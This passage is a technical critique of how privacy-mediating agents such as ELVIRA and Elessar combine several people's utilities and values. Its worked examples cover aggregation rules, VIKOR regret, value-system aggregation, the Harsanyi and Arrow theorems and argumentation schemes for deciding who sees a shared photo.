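The calculation also counts utility twice, once as a separate factor and again through self-enhancement. For someone who puts self-enhancement first, a change in utility can move the value score by 8 points out of a possible 20.

### What multiplication does

In the 2020 outline and the 2021 paper, a person's score for an option is u × v. With the figures above, Alice's score is 12 × 6 = 72 for the compromise and 16 × (−6) = −96 for her own policy. ELVIRA makes the same calculation for Bob and Charlie and adds the three results. Mosca and Such's version of the example uses different closeness figures and value orders, and its totals are −35 for ⟨2, 2⟩ and 31.5 for ⟨2, 3⟩. Alice's policy comes last and the compromise first, so ELVIRA recommends the compromise after considering possible objections to it.

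Multiplying utility by the value score gives a positive result when both are negative. Under the 2021 formula, an option with a utility of −10 for Alice and a value score of −1 would have scored +10. The 2022 formula corrects this by making the score negative whenever both factors are negative. Other problems with the signs remain, as a few simple cases show. Mosca and Such do not test these cases. The last column of the table gives the sum of the two numbers for comparison.

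| Utility | Value score | ELVIRA's score (2022) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −10 | 9 |
| −10 | −1 | −10 | −11 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 10 | −10 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

When the value score is negative, an option's overall score falls as its utility rises. With a value score of −1, raising utility from 1 to 10 lowers the overall score from −1 to −10, the same score as losing 10 utility with a value score of 1. Similarly, if an option has slightly negative utility for Alice, its overall score falls as it fits her values better.

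Alice's own policy is an example. It scores −96 partly because she would gain so much from it. If she gained only 5, it would score −30. A group total can therefore be far below zero even when all three friends gain utility, so the totals of −35 and 31.5 do not show that one option would harm the group and the other would benefit it.

A value score of 0 causes a different problem, because it removes utility from the calculation. An option with a utility of 10 for Alice and one with a utility of −10 both score 0. This can happen even if she cares about the values involved, because the values promoted and demoted can cancel out. Of the 81 ways to mark four directions as +1, 0 or −1, seven give a value score of 0. One of the seven is the alternative reading of ⟨2, 3⟩ above, so the compromise scores either 72 or 0 for Alice, depending on how the designer judges two directions.

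An additive score avoids these faults, because more utility or a better fit with values always raises it. But it needs a common scale and a decision about how much each part should count. One way to put both parts on a common scale is to divide Alice's utility by 18, which is what she would get if everyone she wants saw the photo, and her value score by its maximum of 10. With equal weights, her own policy then scores 0.89 − 0.60 = 0.29, and the compromise scores 0.67 + 0.60 = 1.27. The compromise still wins, but her own policy no longer scores so badly. Her policy would win only if utility had more than about 84 per cent of the weight. Alice could understand a weight expressed as a percentage and object to it, but the product has no such weight.

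Mosca and Such chose multiplication so that utility and values would have equal influence whatever their ranges. This works for ranking one person's options but not for combining scores across people. Doubling all of Alice's utilities doubles all her scores, which leaves her ranking unchanged but gives her twice the influence on the group's total. Value scores never exceed 10, while utility grows with the number of wanted viewers, so a friend with hundreds of close contacts could outweigh the other two.

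Multiplication has the advantage of favouring balanced options. An option with 5 for utility and 5 for values scores 25, while one with 9 and 1 scores only 9. Adding the numbers would give both options 10. A designer could keep this advantage by rescaling both measures to run from 0 to 1 before multiplying. More utility would then never lower the score, although an option at the bottom of either scale would still score 0.

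### Simulations against three simpler rules

Mosca and Such compared ELVIRA with three other rules in thousands of simulated conflicts. The first rule chooses the option with the highest total utility, ignoring values; the second chooses the option with the highest total value score, ignoring utility; and the third follows the uploader's preference, as Facebook does. For each conflict, the software picked a group of users and gave them random sharing policies and a random appetite for over- or under-sharing. Each user also had a random value order, which stayed the same throughout a simulation, and the closeness of each friendship was a random number from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the utility and the value score per person and conflict, and divided the utility by the size of the network.

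The 2022 experiments used artificial networks of 100 to 2,500 users in which a few people have very many links, as in real social networks. The conflicts involved groups of two, three, five or ten people. ELVIRA ranked second on both measures, behind the utility-only rule on utility and the value-only rule on values. Its utility gap with the utility-only rule shrank as groups grew, and in one experiment it was no longer statistically significant for groups of ten. Letting the uploader decide did badly on both measures.

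The researchers also varied how much a cropped or blurred photo counts, from α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 to α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. They found no significant difference in ELVIRA's utilities and concluded that the choice of these numbers is not critical. But the change reduces the loss for each wanted viewer who is left out by almost nine tenths, so average utility should rise unless hardly anyone is left out. The effect may have been too small to detect among the many random differences between conflicts.

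The other tests used parts of the real Facebook network, with 769, 1,446 and 4,039 users. Each had 500 conflicts between three people. The table gives effect sizes averaged over the three networks, where a positive number means ELVIRA did better.

| ELVIRA compared with | Utility, 2021 | Utility, 2022 | Values, 2021 | Values, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | −0.40 | −0.29 | 1.45 | 1.09 |
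| Values only | 0.36 | 0.32 | −0.59 | −0.38 |
| Uploader decides | 0.23 | 0.35 | 1.58 | 1.60 |

All the differences are statistically significant. Mosca and Such describe the effects as medium or large, but the large ones are all in the value scores. Their description is generous for utility if the effect sizes are standardised differences between averages, as is usual for this kind of test, because 0.2 is then conventionally small and 0.5 medium. They also say that ELVIRA comes very close to the utility-only rule on utility, but by these figures it is about halfway between the utility-only and value-only rules.

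### How much the comparison proves

Mosca and Such conclude that ELVIRA offers the best trade-off between utility and values. This result follows partly from the rules it was compared with. No rule choosing from the same options can achieve more total utility than one that maximises utility, or a better value score than one that maximises that score, and a rule that considers both will tend to score in between. The utility-only rule produces more utility than ELVIRA, so calling ELVIRA's trade-off "best" requires a judgement about how much utility to give up for a better value score.

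Choosing between the utility-only and value-only rules by coin toss is a useful minimum standard, because its average results would also fall between those of the two rules. A coin that picked the value-only rule three times out of four would cover three quarters of the gap in values but only one quarter of the gap in utility. Going by the 2022 effect sizes, ELVIRA covers about three quarters of the gap in values and about half of the gap in utility. This calculation is rough, since effect sizes for different pairs of rules do not strictly add up, but it suggests that ELVIRA is better than a coin toss and that its result is not just an effect of the comparison.

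An additive rule would be a harder test. In every conflict, it would choose the option with the highest weighted sum of the group's total utility and total value score. No other rule choosing from the same options could beat it on both averages, because that would require a higher weighted sum in at least one conflict. Trying different weights would show how much utility the group gives up for each gain in value score, and whether ELVIRA's product falls short of what was possible. The published simulations include no rule of this kind.

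The definition of the values also puts the uploader-decides rule at a disadvantage. In the simulations every value order is equally likely, so each direction has an average weight of 2.5. Any friend's own policy demotes openness to change, which lowers each person's score by 2.5 points on average, while the compromise raises it by 2.5. The uploader-decides rule can never choose the compromise, so on this direction alone it starts 5 points behind on a 20-point scale. This partly explains the largest effects in the table. The compromise can lose points on other directions, so it may not score higher in every conflict. But a different definition of openness to change could have reduced the difference considerably without any change in how people shared their photos.

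Random preferences make the results harder to apply to real friends. Somebody who puts security first would probably ask for a smaller audience, but in the simulations their value order has no connection with their policy. Friends are also likely to agree more often than strangers do. A simpler rule might do nearly as well as ELVIRA if utility and values usually favor the same option, but if they often conflict, negative value scores will be common and the faults of the product will matter more. The Facebook networks can't be used to find out how often they conflict, because they provide only the links between users, while the closeness, policies and value orders are still random. A better simulation would take all three from the same real people, since how their values relate to their policies determines how often utility and values conflict.

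## Combining several people's scores into one choice

ELVIRA adds up the three friends' scores and recommends the option with the highest total. Other combination rules would often recommend a different option. The table gives invented scores for three possible audiences, X, Y and Z, where 0 means that a person is no better off than if the photo were not shared.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Sum | Product | Minimum |
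|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 90 | 1 |
| Y | 8 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 144 | 3 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 100 | 4 |

X has the highest sum, Y the highest product and Z the highest minimum. X gives Charlie almost nothing, but Alice and Bob gain enough to make up for it in the total. The product is especially sensitive to low scores. It falls by two thirds if Charlie's score drops from 3 to 1, but by only a fifth if Alice's drops from 10 to 8. The minimum depends only on the lowest score.

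*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) treats the three rules as members of one family, with a number α for how heavily a rule penalizes inequality. In the usual form of this family, a person's score u counts as u^(1 − α)/(1 − α), and the rule adds up the results. At α = 0, this is the ordinary sum. At α = 1, the rule adds the logarithms of the scores, which ranks options exactly as the product does. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score matters. In the table, X wins until α reaches about 0.6, Y wins over the fairly wide range from there to about 2.5, and Z wins above that.

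Each rule has a known weakness, and *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes several of them. The sum does not distinguish a balanced option from an unbalanced one with the same total. The minimum ignores gains to anyone who is not worst off, so an option that gave the friends 50, 50 and 4 would only tie with Z unless the second-lowest scores were also compared. The product avoids both problems as long as every score is positive, but it does not guarantee that everybody will accept the result. It would still recommend Y even if Charlie refused anything below 4. The paper therefore adds a penalty for options outside the range that all parties find acceptable.

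### Comparing one person's scores with another's

If Charlie's agent multiplies all his scores by ten, or adds ten to each, the recommendations change, even though the order and relative differences of his preferences stay the same.

| Charlie's scores for X, Y, Z | Sum picks | Product picks | Minimum picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 10, 30, 40 | Z | Y | X |
| 11, 13, 14 | X | X | X |

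Choosing the option with the highest sum treats a point for Alice as worth as much as a point for Charlie, so Charlie's favourite option wins if his scores are ten times larger. Choosing the option with the highest minimum treats equal scores as equal welfare. With the larger scores, Charlie no longer looks badly off, so this rule selects the option he likes least. *FairFRESH* (2026), which describes a program that recommends food to households, notes that the sum can favour members whose utilities are scaled up, and the minimum those whose utilities are scaled down.

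The product does not need a common unit, because multiplying Charlie's scores by ten multiplies every option's product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. It does need a meaningful zero, usually what each person gets if there is no agreement, and adding ten to Charlie's scores moves that zero. It also fails with negative scores, since two of them multiply to a positive number. ELVIRA's scores are often negative, so before multiplying them across people, an agent would have to discard every option that leaves somebody worse off than no agreement, which in effect gives everyone a veto.

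A common remedy for the sum is to rescale each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. X then scores 1, 1 and 0, Y scores 0.6, 0.25 and 0.67, and Z scores 0, 0 and 1. X still has the highest sum, but Y now has the highest minimum. This rescaling assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If Charlie hardly cared and had scored the options 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, rescaling would make his slight preference look as strong as anyone else's.

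The choice between two reasonable ways of rescaling people's weights can change which option wins. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages the weights that stakeholders give to different factors, after rescaling each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1. The paper mentions that the weights could be made to add up to 1 instead. If one stakeholder cares only about the first of two factors and another weights the two in the ratio 3 to 4, making the squares add up to 1 gives weights of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the average favours the first factor by 2 to 1. Making the weights add up to 1 gives (1, 0) and (0.43, 0.57), and the average favours the first factor by 2.5 to 1. An option that scores 2.2 on the second factor alone would therefore beat one that scores 1 on the first alone when the squares add up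 to 1, but lose to it when the weights do.

### Which compromise people prefer

Philosophers and economists have mostly argued for particular rules from principles or single examples. Moore and colleagues instead asked people to imagine that a local health department wanted opinions on three proposals, each of which would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts, for instance through cheaper visits or shorter waits. Participants chose the "best compromise", and most saw charts to help with the numbers. Each way of presenting the scenarios had 102 participants. When the highest sum and the highest product belonged to different proposals, people strongly preferred the proposal with the highest product.

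In one set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. With these numbers, the sum and the product can clearly disagree in only one way. The sum is higher when two groups get 101 and the third gets 1 (a total of 203), while the product is higher when each group gets 51 (a total of 153). The minimum is also higher with the even split, so these scenarios show only that people dislike leaving one group with almost nothing. Moore and colleagues had a second set with benefits drawn at random between 1 and 101, which is better suited to separating the product from the minimum. They also cite earlier experiments by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues in which people preferred the sum to the minimum. Together, the studies support something between the sum and the minimum, like option Y.

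This evidence comes from people judging on behalf of strangers, with everyone's benefits already in the same units. Friends deciding about their own photo have a stake in the result and no ready-made unit for comparing their benefits. The sum and the product usually agreed, differing in 0.8 per cent of the possible scenarios in the first set and about 17 per cent in the second. An agent could calculate both and tell the friends when the choice of rule matters.

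### Elessar: total regret and the largest single regret

A personal agent can also look for a compromise by measuring what people miss out on. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has one main user but also weighs the values of the other people present. Its example is an app that shares its user's location. The user, Frank, has promised his mother, Grace, to tell her where he is when he is away from home. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who has forbidden him to publish Harold's location. The app can share their location with everybody, only their common friends, or only Grace.

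Elessar chooses with VIKOR, a method for decisions with several criteria. It first finds the best and the worst score that any option achieves on each criterion. An option's regret on a criterion is then

regret = weight × (best − score)/(best − worst),

which is 0 for the best option and equals the full weight for the worst. S is the total of an option's regrets and R is the largest single one. The method rescales both to run from 0 to 1 across the options and combines them:

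Q = k · (S − Smin)/(Smax − Smin) + (1 − k) · (R − Rmin)/(Rmax − Rmin).

The option with the lowest Q wins. The number k sets how much the total counts compared with the largest regret. If we treat Alice, Bob and Charlie as three criteria with a weight of 1 each and set k to 0.5, we get the following results for X, Y and Z.

| Option | Alice's regret | Bob's regret | Charlie's regret | S | R | Q |
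|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1.48 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |

Y wins, and would keep winning until k reached about 0.67, after which X would win. In Elessar, if the best option's lead is smaller than a threshold and it is not also the best on both S and R, the agent may pick any option whose Q is within that threshold of the lowest.

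Ajmeri and colleagues connect R with the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. Yet Z, the minimum rule's choice, comes last here for every k. The minimum rule compares how much each person ends up with, while VIKOR measures how far each person falls short of their own best option. Alice gets more than Charlie under Z, but Z is the worst of the three options for her, so VIKOR assigns her the full regret.

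In the Times Square example, each criterion is one value (pleasure, privacy, recognition or security) for one person. Harold's privacy has a weight of 4, Frank's pleasure and recognition have 2 each, and every other criterion has 1. Telling everybody has the lowest total regret, 4.5 against 5 for telling only Grace. But its largest single regret is 4, for Harold's privacy, while telling only Grace causes no single regret above 2. With k at 0.5, Q is 0.50 for telling everybody and 0.17 for telling only Grace, so the app tells only Grace.

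This respects Harold's wishes, but it depends on counting each person's regret separately for each value. Telling only Grace gives Frank regrets of 2 for pleasure, 2 for recognition and 1 for security. His total of 5 is larger than Harold's 4 when the app tells everybody. If R measured each person's total regret, telling everybody would be best on both S and R, and the app would break Harold's prohibition. Elessar therefore protects a person with one strong concern more than a person with several moderate ones. That may be right for privacy, but it results from how the method counts regrets, and Ajmeri and colleagues describe R only as the worst regret of an individual.

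#### The simulations

To test Elessar, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students, 81 per cent of them men, about their attitudes to privacy and whom they would tell about their location in situations such as a graduation ceremony, a hurricane and a visit to a bar with a fake ID. The researchers then simulated 580 app users, each with the preferences of one respondent. The users moved among eight places for 2,000 steps, in three runs. The researchers compared Elessar with an agent that followed only its main user's preferences, one that chose the most restrictive policy anyone preferred, and one that chose the most common preference.

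| Rule | Average utility | Lowest utility in an interaction | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Main user only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

"Fairness" here is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users' accumulated utilities over a period. Elessar's clearest success was roughly halving the worst loss compared with the majority and main-user rules. Its average utility was only about 2 per cent above the majority rule's. In simulated societies dominated by privacy-cautious, case-by-case or unconcerned users, Elessar again had the best worst case and the highest fairness. Where unconcerned users dominated, the majority rule had a slightly higher average utility, 1.387 against 1.383.

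The most restrictive rule had the worst losses. Some respondents wanted others to know where they were, and the rule overruled them whenever a companion preferred secrecy. The same could happen with photographs if an agent, by default, shared them only with the audience the strictest friend would allow.

Ajmeri and colleagues say that the majority rule corresponds to maximising utility, but Elessar had a higher average utility than that rule in three of the four societies, which would be impossible if the rule maximised the total. The simulations therefore compare Elessar with common practices, but not with rules that maximise the sum, product or minimum of people's utilities. The researchers also set the ut
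ility values in advance, assuming that a user is happiest with the policy they chose in the survey.

### Combining values before scoring the options

Instead of combining scores for each option, an agent can first combine the friends' values into one value system and then judge every option by it. This suits decisions that recur, or groups too large to consult each time. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the value system that lies closest to everyone's. They minimise the distance

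Uₚ = [Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢⱼ − sⱼ|ᵖ]^(1/p),

where xᵢⱼ is person i's number for item j, sⱼ is the group's number and wᵢ is the person's influence. Statisticians call this ℓp-regression. The method runs twice, once to agree on how far each action promotes or demotes each value, and once to agree on how important the values are.

The exponent p decides how heavily large disagreements count. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie give security weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

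| p | Group's weight | What it is | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | median | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.47 | mean | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| ∞ | 0.55 | midpoint of the extremes | 0.95 | 0.35 |

Setting p = 1 minimizes the total distance, and the result would stay at 0.3 even if Charlie's weight fell to 0.4. At p = ∞, only the lowest and highest weights affect the result, so Bob could change his weight to anything between 0.2 and 0.9 and the result would be the same.

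Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. The first label is misleading if "utilitarian" means maximising the sum of people's scores. The paper on heart transplants shows that when a person's score for an option is a weighted sum of how well it serves each value, adding up everyone's scores gives the same ranking as applying the average weights. Those are the weights p = 2 gives, whereas p = 1 gives the median. For example, the friends might care only about security and benevolence, with each friend's weights adding up to 1. One option scores 1 on security and 0 on benevolence, and another scores 0 and 0.6. The friends' scores add up to 1.4 for the first option and 0.96 for the second, but the median weights favour the second by 0.42 to 0.30.

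#### What happens with real survey data

The 2022 paper applies the method to 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey programme. Lera-Leri and colleagues reduce each country's value system to two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. They intend this as an illustration, not a realistic account of European values. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its people who consider religion important, so 0.5 means indifference. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) adds results for p = 2 and p = 3.

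| Group's preference for religiosity | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every country counts equally | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| Countries count by population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |

With population weights, the combined result for Europe favours permissiveness at p = 2 and religiosity at p = 3. At p = ∞ the result is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and the Czech Republic (0.22), and neither the other 32 countries nor population affects it. A country's weight w effectively multiplies its distance by w^(1/p), so a country with 100 times another's population has 100 times its effective weight at p = 1, 10 times at p = 2, about 1.6 times at p = 10 and the same at p = ∞. The method therefore cannot combine population weights with maximum protection for outliers.

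The 2024 paper also uses value rankings estimated for 795 residents from the Dutch consultation on energy policy. At p = 2, cost-effectiveness comes first with an average rank of 2.14, nature and landscape comes second with 2.53, and the other three values tie at about 2.9. At p = ∞, the egalitarian setting, all five values tie at rank 3, so the result provides no guidance. This happens whenever each value has someone who ranks it first and someone who ranks it last, which is almost certain among so many people.

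The other extreme fails when deciding which values are relevant to which policy options. The most common link, between leadership and having the municipality take charge, appeared in 45 per cent of the estimates. Because no link reached half, p = 1 makes every value irrelevant to every option, while p = ∞ gives every link 0.5, so only the average preserves the differences between links.

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the result moves between the two extremes before choosing p. The halfway point was near 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data, so the same p can favour one extreme in one group and the other extreme in another. The advice is sound, but someone who sees the results first could pick the p that produces the answer they want. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) instead looks for communities of countries in the European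 survey that can agree among themselves. That helps if each community can have its own policy, but not if everyone must share one decision, such as who can see a photo of three friends.

### What Harsanyi and Arrow proved

Two famous theorems bear on this choice, but both depend on conditions that a mediating agent may not meet. One seems to support adding up people's scores, and the other seems to rule out every method of combining preferences.

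The economist John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 concerns choices with uncertain results. Suppose that each person judges gambles by expected utility, meaning the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that the group does the same with the same probabilities, and that it is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant:

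W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + c.

If the group must also prefer whatever some members prefer and nobody opposes, all the weights can be positive.

The product does not fit these conditions. For example, option A gives Alice 9 and Bob 1, option B gives Alice 1 and Bob 9, and option C gives them 4 each. A coin toss between A and B gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so both prefer it to C. An agent that maximises the expected product values the toss at 9 and C at 16, so it chooses C against both their preferences. The agent could instead multiply their expected utilities, which values the toss at 25. But it would then value the toss more than either of its possible results, which are worth 9 each, and expected-utility theory does not allow that. Some people would defend this preference because a coin toss gives both people a fair chance. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under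 risk* (2026) notes that economists have debated what the theorem implies about fair distribution at least since Peter Diamond's objection of 1967.

Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weight each person gets, so it doesn't show that Alice, Bob and Charlie should count equally. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) points out that comparisons between people enter through those weights. The theorem also gives little support to ELVIRA's sum, because it applies to utilities that describe how people choose between gambles. ELVIRA calculates its scores from friendship links and a value order, without asking anyone about risks.

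Kenneth Arrow's theorem concerns rules that have only people's rankings to work with and cannot compare one person's welfare with another's. Such a rule has to turn every possible set of individual rankings into one group ranking. With at least three options and at least two people, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
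- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting can fail to combine several people's value rankings into one. Suppose one friend ranks security first, benevolence second and power third, another ranks benevolence first, power second and security third, and a third ranks power first, security second and benevolence third. Two of the three prefer security to benevolence, two prefer benevolence to power, and two prefer power to security. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they provide no group ranking. An agent that stores only people's value orders can run into this problem when it tries to combine them.

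Fair group decisions are still possible under the theorem. It allows majority voting between two options, and rules that work for most sets of rankings but not all. It also does not apply to rules that use scores comparable across people. The plain sum satisfies natural versions of all three conditions, because the totals for X and Y depend only on people's scores for X and Y. However, scores that are comparable across people are difficult to obtain.

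Rescaling scores to make them look comparable can bring back the dependence on irrelevant options. VIKOR picks Y from X, Y and Z. Suppose somebody adds an option W that gives the friends 5, 5 and 0, so that nobody prefers it to any other option. Charlie's worst score is now 0 instead of 1, and his regret under X falls from 1 to 0.75. X now ties with Y on largest regret and still has a lower total regret, so VIKOR switches from Y to X. Anyone who may propose options could use this to change the outcome. An agent that rescales should therefore fix each person's range before it lists the options, for instance from no agreement to their ideal audience.

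### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities, but Alice may trust D not to pass the photo on while Charlie does not. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) work out what a shared agent should do for principals with different beliefs. They require the agent's plan to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan is better for one principal without being worse for another, when each principal judges the plans by their own beliefs.

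Suppose Alice and Bob share an agent that plans their outings. Alice gives rain a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.4, and the agent starts with equal weights. Its aim is to maximise half of Alice's expected utility plus half of Bob's. Each expectation has one part for rain and one for dry weather, so what the agent should do if it rains depends on

½ · 0.8 · (Alice's utility if it rains) + ½ · 0.4 · (Bob's utility if it rains).

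Alice therefore counts twice as much as Bob after rain. If it stays dry, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, and Bob counts three times as much as Alice. In general, the agent multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to the agent's observations. It estimates each principal's future utility using that principal's own beliefs. If both had the same beliefs, their relative weights would never change, and the method would reduce to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

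Critch and Russell show the advantage of shifting weights with the example of a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the agent gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Splitting it gives each only 20. No agent with fixed weights can offer them both 27, because it would either split the cake or give it to the same person whatever its colour.

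Critch and Russell prove a theorem but do not test whether people would accept such an arrangement. In its favour, both principals would agree to it willingly, since each expects to do better under it. People also make bets of this kind on purpose, and a friend who keeps predicting trouble correctly might reasonably expect to be listened to more.

The bet's expected gains come from beliefs that cannot both be right. Splitting the cake produces a total utility of 40, while the bet produces 30 whatever the colour. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each person can expect 15 from the bet and 20 from sharing. Critch and Russell assume that the principals have considered each other's beliefs and still disagree. Many friends would instead talk until they were less sure, which would make the bet less attractive. The bet also depends on the loser keeping to the agreement. Critch and Russell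 acknowledge this, and also that principals usually keep some control over the agent, which makes it easy for a disappointed one to back out.

The arrangement seems especially hard to accept for photographs. Suppose Alice thought there was a 10 per cent chance that D would pass the photo on, and Charlie thought 50 per cent. If D does pass it on, equal weights become 5 to 1 in Charlie's favour for all later decisions under the agreement. Alice would lose most of her say over pictures of herself because she misjudged a friend. This would also strain the requirement that the agent be role-neutral, because the agent would no longer treat everyone in a photo alike, even though it would still ignore who uploaded it. A more acceptable agent would use people's track records to decide whose forecast to believe, and continue to give their wishes equal weight. In the cake example, Alice and Bob would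 each lose 7 points by their own estimates, but at least one of those estimates is wrong.

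## Deciding by weighing arguments

A combination rule picks an option, but the friends can dispute the choice only by questioning the numbers. People's objections are usually more specific. For example, Charlie might say that E could pass the photo on to strangers, and Alice might answer that she has switched off resharing for the album. Some mediating agents represent such objections and answers directly, and recommend an option only if the case for it still holds after weighing them.

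### The case for an action and the objections to it

In *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney treat the case for an action as a presumption, a reason to act that holds until somebody raises an objection that defeats it. The case has a fixed form: in circumstances R, one should take action A, because it leads to situation S, which achieves goal G and promotes value V. Alice might argue that, since the three friends disagree, she should offer ⟨2, 2⟩, because everyone she wants to reach will then see the photo, which promotes self-enhancement.

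Each part of the case is open to a standard objection, which the researchers call a critical question.

| Critical question | How it could count against Alice |
|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as she describes them? | Bob has changed his mind and now agrees with Charlie. |
| Will the action lead to that situation? | Bob and Charlie will refuse the offer. |
| Does the situation promote the value? | Half of these people never look at photos. |
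| Would another action promote it as well? | Alice could show E the photo in person. |
| Does the action demote another value? | It ignores what Bob and Charlie asked for. |

Atkinson and her co-authors discuss what goes wrong when researchers model reasoning about actions as if it were reasoning about beliefs. If Alice and Charlie disagree about whether E has an account, at least one of them is wrong. But they can both have all the facts right and still disagree about whether E should see the photo, because they may rank their values differently.

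An action's result can depend on what other people do. For example, Alice's offer takes effect only if Bob and Charlie accept it. *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments About Action*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, therefore extends the scheme to joint actions, which combine one choice by each person. The original scheme also covers only the situation immediately after the action, so it would leave out the harm if D reposted the picture a year later. Their later paper *Taking the Long View* adds such long-term effects. Another later paper, *States, goals and values*, adds a way to record disagreement about what achieves a goal. Alice and Bob might both want "our good friends" to see the photo but disagree about whether E is a good friend.

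### How a person's values can block an attack

An objection is itself an argument, so people can object to it too. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to determine which arguments to accept based only on which arguments attack which others. A set of arguments is acceptable if no member attacks another and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back.

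E, one of Alice's less close friends, would see the photo under ⟨2, 2⟩ but not under ⟨2, 3⟩. Alice argues for ⟨2, 2⟩ because E was there that evening and would otherwise feel left out, which appeals to self-transcendence. Charlie argues for ⟨2, 3⟩ because E might pass the photo on to strangers, which appeals to security and therefore to conservation. The arguments attack each other because the friends can choose only one policy. Each argument is acceptable on its own by Dung's definition, so the definition doesn't determine which policy to choose.

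In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon break such ties using the values behind the arguments. An attack succeeds unless the person judging ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. In Alice's questionnaire results, self-transcendence came first and conservation third. Suppose Charlie puts conservation first.

| | Judged by Alice's value order | Judged by Charlie's value order |
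|---|---|---|
| "E might pass it on" attacks "E would feel left out" | fails | succeeds |
| "E would feel left out" attacks "E might pass it on" | succeeds | fails |
| Verdict | ⟨2, 2⟩ | ⟨2, 3⟩ |

Alice then answers that she has switched off resharing. Her answer attacks a factual claim, so it should succeed whatever anybody's values are. Charlie's argument then falls, and nothing is left to attack Alice's. The verdict becomes ⟨2, 2⟩ by his value order as well as hers, although neither has changed their priorities. If they still disagreed after settling the facts, they would at least know the cause was a difference in values.

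This approach assigns values to people's reasons for an option rather than to the option itself. ELVIRA's fixed rules count the policy ⟨2, 2⟩ as promoting Alice's self-enhancement because she asked for it. Under this approach, the same policy promotes self-transcendence because her reason concerns E's feelings. This reflects what people say more faithfully, but it also rewards anyone who can find a considerate reason for a selfish wish.

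Value-based argumentation also does not account for how much is at stake. Suppose Charlie could lose his job if the photo got out, while E would be only slightly disappointed to miss it. E's disappointment still takes priority under Alice's value order, because self-transcendence ranks above conservation. When two people reach different verdicts, the method explains why they disagree but does not resolve the disagreement. The friends would still have to combine their value orders, with the difficulties that involves, or decide whose order counts.

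### ELVIRA's three stages

ELVIRA adapts the scheme of Atkinson and Bench-Capon to shared photos. It reasons in three stages: describing the situation, settling what the agent believes, and choosing an action.

The description consists of states and the joint actions that lead from one state to another. The friends start in a state of conflict, and there is one state of agreement for each option. A joint action is an offer by the uploader together with each co-owner's answer. With eight options and two co-owners who can each accept or refuse, there are 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 joint actions. ELVIRA discards the 24 in which somebody refuses, since the conflict continues, and considers the other eight. For ten people there would be 11,264 joint actions, but only 22 would end in agreement.

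In the second stage, Mosca and Such assume that all the agents have the same knowledge and interpret the situation in the same way. They also assume that a co-owner will accept an offer if it has the highest score for that person or the highest total for the group.

In the third stage, the uploader's agent builds a case for one audience at a time. It claims that the co-owners will accept the audience, that the audience will produce a certain total score, and that it will promote certain values. A "yes" to any of three critical questions defeats the case:

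- Does another audience have a higher total score?
- Does another audience have at least the same total score and a higher total value score?
- Would any co-owner refuse?

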